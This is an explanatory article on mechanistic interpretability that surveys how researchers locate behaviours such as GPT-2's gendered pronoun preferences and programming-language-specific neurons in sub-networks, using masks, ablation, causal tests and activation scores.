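# Locating learned behaviours in sub-networks of neural networks: gender association and the ability to write code

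## What a sub-network is and what locating a behaviour would mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, gave OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the nurse is a woman, so the preference must come from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has more than a hundred million of them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, ask where in the weights a preference like this is located. It may be spread over the whole network, or confined to a small part that someone could find, inspect and remove. The same question arises for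 much broader abilities, such as writing code.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list starts the token's residual stream, which Li and Subramani (2026) describe in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* as a shared communication channel running through the model. Each part of the model computes something from the current list and adds the result back to it, so what an early layer adds stays available to every later layer.

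Attention heads and feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At the token "that", for example, a head can add a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens, including "nurse", to the stream. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) gives its output as W₂ · σ(W₁ · x), where x is the residual stream at that position, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Each entry of σ(W₁ · x) is a single number, the activation of one neuron at that token. The neuron adds its column of W₂, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. After the last layer, another table of weights converts the stream at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula then turns the scores into probabilities, including the 22.4%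 and the 3.1%.

The number of parts in a network depends on how finely one divides it. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 parts if one counts attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts neurons. There is no special reason to treat either count as the right one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, because a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things.

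### Masks and sub-networks

A network with weights w gives the output f(x; w) on input x. A sub-network is f(x; m * w), where the mask m is a list of zeros and ones, as long as w, that multiplies the weights one by one. A one leaves a weight unchanged and a zero removes it.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used binary masks to look for parts of a network with a function. They froze a trained network, chose a target task, and searched for a mask that kept performance on the task with as few weights as possible. They allowed only zeros and ones because values in between could rescale the weights, and so change the function the network performs. A network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible masks, so the existence of sub-networks is trivial. The interesting claim is that one particular small sub-network carries one particular behaviour.

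Masks can also cover neurons or heads. Setting a neuron's activation to zero has the same effect as setting its column of W₂ to zero, so a mask over neurons is a mask over weights that keeps or removes them in blocks. The same is true of a head and its output weights. Csordás and colleagues preferred to mask single weights because two functions can share a neuron while using different weights to reach it. Other researchers describe a sub-network as a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them.

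### Switching a part off

Ablation means switching off part of a network and watching what changes. Zero-ablation sets the part's activation to zero, and mean-ablation sets it to its average over some collection of texts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a neuron's activation is normally about 5 and rises to 6 after "nurse", mean-ablation removes little more than the rise, while zero-ablation also removes the constant 5, on which later layers may depend.

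The choice of texts to average over also matters. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) averages over the model's training data, whereas *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the mean over the prompts for the task being studied. An average over prompts about nurses, for example, still contains whatever those prompts have in common.

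Li and Janson separate two ways ablation can do harm. It deletes information the part carried, and it may also insert a misleading value, which they call spoofing. To estimate how much of the harm comes from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2-small, with prompts that mention two people and require the model to name the one who received something. For the median component, the least damaging constant caused only 11.1% of the loss caused by zero-ablation and 33.0% of that caused by mean-ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance therefore came from the inserted value. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a starker case, in which zero-ablation and resampling (replacing an activation with its value on another input) gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A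 claim that removing a part destroyed a behaviour is hard to assess without knowing what replaced that part.

### Selective, necessary, sufficient, or the only one

Someone who announces the discovery of a model's "gender neurons" could mean four different things.

The weakest claim is that the neurons are selective, meaning they respond more to gendered text than to other text. Recording their activity is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show what would happen without them. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), researchers picked out neurons selective for the "Agent" of a sentence, the one who performs the action, and ablated them. The score for recognising Agents fell by 2.9% and 1.9% in the two smaller models but rose by 1.9% and 14.4% in the two larger ones, where the selective neurons were, if anything, hindering recognition.

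A part is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the rest is switched off. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. If an output requires both A and B, as in an AND gate, each part is necessary but not sufficient. If either part is enough, as in an OR gate, each is sufficient but not necessary, and a researcher who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters. This second arrangement occurs in transformers, where "backup" heads take over part of a job when the head that normally does it fails.

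*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a group that passes both tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, six neurons in six layers raise the probability of words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Damage was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while removing six random neurons barely changed most predictions. Removing all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four others, which rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts of every kind, gave a median of 0.053. The six are sufficient only in a relative sense, because all the attention heads and all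 the other layers were left intact. They are necessary only as a group, since removing any one of them did almost no damage.

A group of neurons often passes one test and fails the other. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines the neurons in BERT, an older language model, that help a classifier tell machine-written text from human text. Selected sets of 53 to 92 neurons passed a sufficiency test. But for five of the six text generators studied, mean-ablating the set did not hurt the classifier, which could use redundant information elsewhere among the 9,216 neurons.

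The strongest claim is that a part is the only one that can produce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of why showing that a part is sufficient does not establish this. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to its output along two independent paths, A and B. The circuit {A} reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does {B}. Looking for the smallest circuit does not help, because the two are the same size. Only intervening on A and B separately reveals that the network uses both.

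The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied small networks on toy tasks and found several circuits that each reproduced the behaviour without error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) presents evidence of the same in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. Uniqueness matters most to anyone who wants to remove a behaviour, because another circuit may still produce it. In the copying network, for example, deleting path A leaves the output unchanged.

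### Separate parts

A part that a behaviour needs may also serve every other behaviour. A computer's power supply, for example, is necessary for spell-checking but not specific to it. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in language models. They located circuits of attention heads and feed-forward layers for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, and removed each in turn. The circuits mattered for most tasks but were not specific to them. With one of the two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

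Double dissociation is a test from neuroscience for whether two tasks rely on separate parts. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call it the gold standard in that field. If D(T, S) is the loss on task T when part S is removed, then parts S₁ and S₂ show a double dissociation between tasks 1 and 2 when D(1, S₁) and D(2, S₂) are large while D(2, S₁) and D(1, S₂) are small. Finding only that removing S₁ harms task 1 but not task 2 is weak evidence, because task 1 may be more fragile. Finding the reverse for S₂ rules out that explanation.

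Csordás and colleagues found a clear example in a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, that they trained to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d. They found a mask for each sum, then inverted it to remove exactly the weights it had kept. Without the weights for the first sum, accuracy was 2% on that sum and 100% on the second. Without the weights for the second sum, accuracy was 99% on the first and 2% on the second.

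A network is modular when its parts carry out different functions and can be disrupted independently. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes the ideal case: every sub-task is necessary for the overall task, a single group of neurons performs it, and that group does nothing else. A part can matter even if it also does other things or shares a sub-task with other parts. Saha and colleagues point out that finding different neurons active for two kinds of input does not establish that the network has separable machinery for them. Removing any sizeable piece of a network tends to harm performance, so Hod and colleagues compared each group with random groups of the same size from the same layer.

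### Factual and stereotypical gender

When Vig and colleagues changed the prompt to "The man said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, odds of about 13 to 1. The odds for "she" after "nurse" were about 7 to 1. GPT-2 favoured one pronoun in both cases, but only the preference after "nurse" is a mistake. Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "sister" and "she". Stereotypical gender is what a model infers from a stereotype, as in "nurse" and "she", and it varies between periods and cultures. Veloso and Schütze, whose GKnow benchmark separates the two, found that Llama-3.1-8B preferred the expected gendered word on 100% of factual prompts and 78.75% of stereotypical ones. The distinction is not always clear. They count first names as factual but acknowledge that a name can mislead.

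The aim of removing gender bias is to remove the stereotype while keeping the meaning of words like "sister". This requires finding a part of the network that contributes to the stereotype but not to that meaning, so showing that some neurons matter for gendered words in general is of little use.

### Models trained on code

Surveys such as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) and *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) divide models that write code into general-purpose and code-specialised ones. Code-specialised models learn mostly from code and general-purpose models mostly from other text, but both learn from some of each. Questions about internal structure need a third class for code-only models, such as the small transformers that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained only on Python. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*,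 collected the training-data proportions for four well-known model families. Multiplying them out gives the amounts in the last column.

| Model | Kind | Training tokens | Share of code | Code tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | general | 1.4 trillion | 4.5% | 0.06 trillion |
| LLaMA-3 | general | over 15 trillion | about 17% | 2.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-Coder | code-specialised | 2 trillion | 87% | 1.7 trillion |
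| StarCoder2 | code-specialised, nearly code-only | about 4 trillion | almost all | 4 trillion |

The labels describe the proportion of code in a model's training data, which can be misleading. LLaMA-3, a general model, was trained on more code than DeepSeek-Coder. Maveli and colleagues also found little correlation between specialisation and success when they asked 15 models to write out well-known algorithms.

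The kinds of model differ more in what they can show about separate parts. A Python-only model has hardly any abilities other than coding, so it can show only whether different coding operations, such as closing a string and counting brackets, use different parts. A general model writes both code and English with one set of weights, so researchers can use it to test whether the two abilities rely on different parts.

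Gender association and code raise two questions. If part of a network is highly active on one kind of input, does that show that the part controls what the network does with that input? And do models trained on code have separate parts for writing it, which one could remove without harming the rest of the network, or only parts that matter for writing it?

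## The argument from high activity to control of behaviour

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 on many prompts like "The nurse said that", records every neuron, and finds a few dozen that are much more active than the rest whenever the model prefers "she". It is tempting to conclude that these neurons produce the preference and that deleting them would remove it. The reasoning has five steps:

1. On any input, only a few neurons are active.
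2. A silent neuron adds nothing to the output.
3. So the active neurons fix the output on that input.
4. The same neurons are active whenever the behaviour occurs, and rarely otherwise.
5. So those neurons are the behaviour's sub-network.

The first three steps are close to true in some models, and the fourth may hold for one behaviour and fail for another. The conclusion does not follow even if all four are true, because the active neurons determine the whole output, including its grammar and topic, and the preference for "she" may come from only a few of them. Activity measures how strongly a neuron responds, but control also depends on how that response affects the output.

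### Evidence that few neurons are active

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted active neurons in T5, an older language model from Google. On an average token, only about 3% of the neurons in T5-Base had an activation above zero. Before training, the figure was about 50%, because random weights give a neuron positive and negative inputs equally often. In the first layer, every neuron was active on at least some of the 409,600 tokens tested, but about 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth of them and a few on about half, so the low average does not come from a few neurons that are always active and many that never are.

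Sparse activity is weak evidence that each neuron specialises in its own kind of input. Li and colleagues found similar sparsity in image classifiers that they trained on random labels, where there is nothing meaningful to specialise in. They suspect that the training process itself lowers activations.

A silent neuron, one whose activation is zero, adds nothing because a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its column of weights. T5 in these experiments used the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into exactly zero. According to *Prox* (2026), most current models, including Llama-3 and Qwen3, use SwiGLU instead. In SwiGLU, a neuron's activation is SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where x is the input, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This product is often small but rarely exactly zero, so thousands of quiet neurons may together add a lot.

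Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, tested whether the most active parts of a model are enough to maintain its performance. They ran Meta's OPT models, with 30 to 175 billion parameters, twice on each input. In the first run they recorded which attention heads and neurons produced large outputs, and in the second they used only those. Performance stayed similar with up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons switched off, a property they call contextual sparsity.

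The result from Liu and colleagues supports the argument less than it seems to. They ranked parts by the size of their output, which for a neuron is its activation multiplied by the length of its column of weights, so a very active neuron with small weights could be left out. They also found that the parts kept varied with the input, so although a small set is enough for each input, there may be no single small set that is enough for a behaviour.

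Li and Subramani measured how consistently the same neurons are important across examples of a task. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer, then calculated what share of these were selected in at least half of the examples. The median share was 3.9%, compared with 88.6% for attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. They selected neurons by estimated effect, not by activity, so highly active neurons might recur more often. Still, mostly different neurons matter from one addition problem to the next. The few that do recur are fairly specific to their task. Removing them lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did.

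### Turning activity into a score

Applying the argument requires a score for each neuron. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) defines four such scores, each computed from a neuron's activations z over a dataset. The last two columns of the table give these scores for two imaginary neurons.

| Measure | Definition | Neuron always at 5 | Neuron at 50 on one token in 100, otherwise 0 |
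|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | share of tokens with z above 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Mean absolute value | average of z, ignoring its sign | 5 | 0.5 |
| Root mean square | square root of the average of z² | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | square root of the average of (z − mean)² | 0 | 4.97 |

The first three measures are based on how a neuron's activation departs from zero, its assumed default. Standard deviation is instead based on the idea that a neuron stuck at one value carries no information. The constant neuron therefore ranks first by mean absolute value and last by standard deviation. Frequency suits ReLU best because it doesn't count negative activations, which can be large in a SwiGLU neuron.

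A neuron that is busy on all text will score highly on text about nurses. To deal with this, Pochinkov and Schoots compare two datasets, one for the ability they want to remove and one for everything they want to keep:

score = importance on the "forget" data / (importance on the "retain" data + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If coding is the ability to remove, a neuron that averages 6 on code and 6 on other text scores about 1, while a neuron that averages 0.2 on code and 0.01 on other text scores about 20. Because the ratio measures relative difference rather than size, a neuron with hardly any output can rank highest. Deleting the neurons with the highest ratios still harmed coding more than general text prediction in the experiments.

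Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, score single weights instead, in order to find masks that give a model a particular persona. Their score for the weight wᵢⱼ, which connects input j to output i, is its size multiplied by the mean absolute activation of input j. For each output they keep the weights with the highest scores. They also have a contrastive version for opposed personas, such as introvert and extrovert:

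score = size of wᵢⱼ × φ( (μ₊ − μ₋) / (√(σ₊ + σ₋) + ε) )

The means μ and variances σ come from data for the two personas, and φ is a function such as ReLU. Dividing by the spread makes a difference of 0.2 count for much more in a neuron that normally varies by 0.1 than in one that varies by 5.

A sub-network built only from parts with a high contrast will usually lack something the behaviour depends on, because contrasts leave out parts that every task needs. Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were whole feed-forward layers and three were attention heads, one of which gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the prompt itself. Across their models, removing the components that two tasks shared generally did more damage than removing those that belonged to one task, though addition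 was the exception.

### A four-neuron example

A small example shows that the most active neurons may not be the ones that control behaviour. In it, four neurons contribute to the difference between the model's scores for "she" and "he", and a positive total means the model prefers "she".

| Neuron | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
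| C | 0.5 | +3 | +1.5 |
| D | 3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Total | | | +1.0 |

Keeping only the two most active neurons, A and B, leaves +0.4. The model still predicts "she" over "he", so A and B would pass as the sub-network in a test that checks only which pronoun is predicted. But A contributes nothing, and the pair's faithfulness is only 40%. C, the least active neuron, contributes the most. Setting it to zero changes the total to −0.5, and the model then predicts "he" over "she".

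Suppose that C's average activation over ordinary text is 0.4. Mean-ablation then replaces 0.5 with 0.4, so C still contributes +1.2 and the total falls only to +0.7. C looks decisive under zero-ablation but minor under mean-ablation because it pushes towards "she" almost as hard on ordinary text. The model's preference does depend on C, but very little of C's push is a response to this prompt.

Multiplying activation by the size of the effect would put C first, which is why scores that include weights are an improvement. But it would also put D second, although D favours "he". The weights in a real score also describe only a neuron's influence on the next part of the network, so A could have very large output weights and still have no effect on the pronoun if it writes something unrelated into the residual stream.

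### Do selective neurons matter in practice?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the link between activity and importance in image classifiers. They computed a selectivity index for each unit, (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest), where μ_max is the unit's mean activity on the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its mean activity on the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's errors grew.

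A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a network that classifies handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, so the more selective units there tended to matter less. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

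This is good evidence against inferring general importance from selectivity. It is weaker evidence about specific behaviours, because Morcos and colleagues measured errors over all classes together. A unit essential for recognising one class in a thousand would hardly affect the total error. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a later experiment that measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the classes they responded to most, and gains on other classes often offset the loss in overall accuracy.

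Removing groups of neurons has produced clearer effects. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites a case in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Removing the ten neurons in one layer that were most informative about a class cut the probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites a similar result from 2019, in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones.

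The same review reports that networks could do without most of their class selectivity, and that reducing it sometimes improved them. It is then unclear why selective neurons appear at all. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that they emerge in the first passes through the training data, and that removing them then does more damage than removing them later. Some of the selectivity in a finished network may therefore be left over from early training.

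### What later layers do with a neuron's output

The four-neuron example gives each neuron a fixed effect per unit of activity. In a transformer, that effect depends on every later layer that reads the residual stream. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two measures of it. The total effect of a part is how much the output changes when a researcher replaces the part's activation and lets the rest of the network respond. The direct effect is how much the output changes when the researcher instead holds every other part at its original value. The indirect effect is the change that reaches the output only through other parts.

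A neuron that is active at the word "nurse" has no direct effect on the predicted pronoun, because an attention head must first carry its information to the final token. McGrath and colleagues measured direct effects and total effects, which include those that pass through later layers, in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. One can therefore infer little about the answer from an early neuron's activity without knowing how later layers use it.

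Later layers can partly cancel what an earlier layer adds to the residual stream. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of successive layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If two such contributions are equally large, the second removes about a fifth of the first. Contributions from layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

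The cancellation develops during training. When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction grew roughly in proportion. They suggest that layers write candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a neuron can be very active in writing a feature that the next layer then removes. They did not find this cancellation in GPT-2, so it gives no reason to doubt the results of Vig and colleagues on that model's pronouns.

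### Backup components

Removing a part of a network does not always show what it was doing, because other parts may take over. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the replacement. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

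Some researchers had attributed backup behaviour to dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by switching off units at random. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to show why an ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the part under study and normally equals some value u. There are two cases:

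- **Backup:** f is 0 as long as x = u, and becomes u if x changes. The output is u before x is removed and u afterwards.
- **Cancellation:** f is always −x. The output is 0 before x is removed and 0 afterwards.

Removing x has no total effect on the output in either case, even though x was producing the entire output in the first case and had no influence on it in the second.

Backup components are a particular problem for methods based on activity. In GPT-2, some attention heads stay largely inactive until the heads that normally do the same job are removed, so a recording of the intact network doesn't reveal their role. Pochinkov and Schoots deal with this by deleting neurons in small batches and recomputing every score after each batch, which worked slightly better than deleting them all at once.

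### Several sub-networks that fit equally well

The copying network with two identical paths had two circuits that fitted equally well, but trained networks can have far more. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network contained 85 different circuits that performed the task perfectly, and each circuit had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

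Results from networks this small could be misleading about language models. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, up to about four. A language model is much larger and learns many more tasks, so these results don't show whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 for the task of naming the person who received something. They searched for a small set of connections that could perform the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both reached 100% accuracy. They shared only 96 connections, close to the number expected by chance. Removing either circuit from the full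 model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Each circuit therefore passes the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency, even though the other can also perform the task.

Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits differ from backup behaviour because they are already active in the intact model. Showing that they are active is harder than showing that they exist, because a search over tens of thousands of connections may find a combination that works in isolation but that the full model does not rely on.

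They also found a path of three connections that reached 86.7% accuracy on its own. In the full model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing the connections one at a time would therefore have missed all three.

It is less clear whether alternative circuits compute different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D must continue a second A B C with D. The researchers varied only how common the copied words were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each worked on the other kind of word. In all but the smallest model, the parts that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The test could detect real differences, since it correctly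 separated two rules in small networks built to use different parts for each rule.

The two studies disagree about whether the circuits share a common core. Twenty of Chen and colleagues' circuits had only 11 connections in common, although those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy. When Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names in the prompt, they found accurate circuits for each half that did not use the three-connection path. Much of the disagreement may arise because one study repeated an ordinary search, while the other steered its search away from circuits it had already found.

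A difference between two circuits is poor evidence of a difference in mechanism. Extracting different circuits for "nurse" and "sister" does not by itself show that stereotypical and factual gender use separate parts of the network, because two searches on "nurse" alone might produce circuits that differ as much. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies widely from input to input, and that small changes in the data or the search settings yield very different circuits.

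### Repairing the argument

A contrast between inputs, a causal test and a random baseline would repair much of the argument.

The prompts being compared should differ in the behaviour they elicit and as little else as possible. For the stereotype about nurses, one could compare "The nurse said that" with the same sentence about an occupation the model links to neither gender. Neurons equally active on both prompts are poor candidates for controlling the stereotype. A second comparison, with "The sister said that", would separate neurons that respond to the stereotype from those that respond to anything female.

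To test whether the candidates control the behaviour, researchers change the candidates' activations and measure the score for "she" minus the score for "he". They should remove them as a group as well as one at a time, because backups can compensate for a single removal. They should also report what they replaced the activations with, since that choice decided whether C looked essential in the four-neuron example. Measuring the effect on "sister" at the same time shows whether the removal also damaged the model's handling of factual gender.

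The random baseline serves the same purpose as the random groups that Hod and colleagues used. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of components, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If a model scores 80% intact, 60% with the random set removed and 20% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. Comparing the circuit with a random set can change the conclusion about whether the model depends on it. In a Boolean logic task, the same heads and feed-forward layers recurred reliably across examples, but removing them did little more harm than removing a random set.

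A random set of the same size is too weak a baseline for neurons chosen by activity. Most neurons are nearly inactive on any given input, so setting a random set to zero will change little. A fairer baseline would use random neurons that are about as active as the candidates.

None of these tests rules out an alternative sub-network. To check for one, a researcher would have to delete the chosen neurons and then search the rest for another group that still produces a bias towards "she".

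## Recording which units are active on gendered text and on code

### Comparing whole layers

The simplest way to look for a part of a model that writes code is to record which units are active on code and on other text, then compare the recordings. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early, informal attempt. The long-term aim was to remove everything except that part, so that the model would continue even a passage of Shakespeare with code.

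The researchers used two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They gave each model four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code, two of them from the Linux kernel. At ten positions near the end of each text, they recorded the list of numbers each layer produced. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of lists.

In both models, nearly all the lists were alike in the first layer and grew less alike over the next few. In later layers, some groups of lists within a category were more alike, especially those for the machine-learning papers. The lists for the news articles hardly resembled one another. These articles shared a style but not a subject, so the similarity within categories probably came from subject matter and vocabulary. The researchers concluded that they had no strong evidence for or against modularity.

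They also pointed out that cosine similarity ignores the length of a list, so a layer that barely responds counts as much as one that responds strongly. A version of the measure that kept the lengths gave similar results. A more basic problem is that the measure cannot distinguish separate units from shared ones, so even a similarity of 0 between code and news would not have shown which they use. Suppose a model has two units. If code gives (1, 0) and news gives (0, 1), each kind of text uses its own unit. If code gives (1, 1) and news gives (1, −1), both kinds of text use both units equally. The similarity is 0 in both cases.

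### Neurons that identify a programming language

Examining neurons one by one avoids this problem. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a property of a text from the activations of a small number of neurons, k. With k = 1, this method finds the single neuron that best predicts the property. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

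Many programming languages use the keyword "return". In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, one neuron in layer 6 is active on "return" only when the surrounding code is in Go. Gurnee and colleagues found similar neurons for French and for patent documents. Setting one of these neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting the kind of text it responds to and had almost no effect on other text.

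The damage was much smaller in larger models. Removing one neuron raised the average loss (a measure of prediction error) on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. A neuron's activity can thus be a very reliable sign of a context even when the model hardly depends on that neuron in that context.

It is also hard to show that a neuron responds to only one thing. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 on their test. But titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations in the data, and the rest were on section headings. This can happen whenever the property is rare. Suppose Go code makes up 1% of a model's text, and a neuron is active on 90% of Go tokens and 1% of all other tokens. Out of 10,000 tokens, the neuron is active on 90 Go tokens and 99 others. It would score well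 on a test with equal numbers of Go and other tokens, even though just over half of its activations in the full text are outside Go.

Gurnee and colleagues also found individual neurons that track a person's gender. The labels were facts about named people, so these neurons concern factual gender. They warn that probing gives limited insight into causes and can miss redundant neurons, because a classifier limited to one neuron leaves out any other that carries the same information.

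### Measuring how specific a neuron is to one language

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to English and to each of eleven coding languages, among them Python, Java and HTML. They studied two Meta models: Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, and CodeLlama 7B, which started from the weights of the general model Llama 2 and then learned from 500 billion tokens of mostly code. Their method, activation-probability entropy, has five steps:

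1. Run the model on text in each language and record the share of tokens on which each neuron is active. Both models use SwiGLU, and a neuron counts as active when SiLU(g · x), the first of the two factors in its activation, is above zero.
2. Divide the neuron's twelve shares by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the results p₁ to p₁₂.
3. Compute the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. This is 0 for a neuron that is active in only one language and ln 12, about 2.48, for one that is equally active in all twelve.
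4. Keep the neurons with the lowest 1% of entropies, provided they are active on a large share of tokens in at least one language. For Llama 3.1 this threshold was 55.4%. Assign each neuron to the languages in which it passes the threshold.
5. Set a language's neurons to zero, about 400 of them by default, and measure how much worse the model predicts text in every language.

The table applies steps 1 to 3 to four imaginary neurons and, for simplicity, three languages.

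| Neuron | Active on Python | Active on Java | Active on C# | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0.37 |
| Q | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| R | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.37 |
| S | 3% | 60% | 60% | 0.79 |

P is specific to Python, and Q is not specific to anything. Step 2 discards the overall level of activity, so R has the same entropy as P, which is why step 4 needs a threshold. S responds to both Java and C#, so its entropy is too high to count as specific to either.

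Kargaran and colleagues found that removing a language's neurons from Llama 3.1 generally harmed that language more than the others. The gap usually widened as they removed more neurons. Two languages show a double dissociation when removing either one's neurons harms that language more than the other. The gap was much smaller for Java and C#, and for C++ and HTML.

Kargaran and colleagues attribute the failures for Java and C# to their similarity to other languages. They took 581 code snippets, each available in seven languages, and measured how often the model's representation of a snippet was closer to that of its translation than to that of any other snippet. C# scored highest overall, with Java and the other C-like languages close behind. If most neurons that respond to Java also respond to C#, few respond to Java alone, and removing the neurons selected for Java will harm C# too. HTML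 was not among the seven languages, so this comparison cannot explain why it also failed.

CodeLlama gave weaker results. Removing the neurons for a programming language had little effect, and removing more than about 12,500 sometimes harmed other languages more than the intended one. Only English had neurons that were clearly specific to it. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that training mostly on code led the programming languages to share neurons, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show whether this is the cause.

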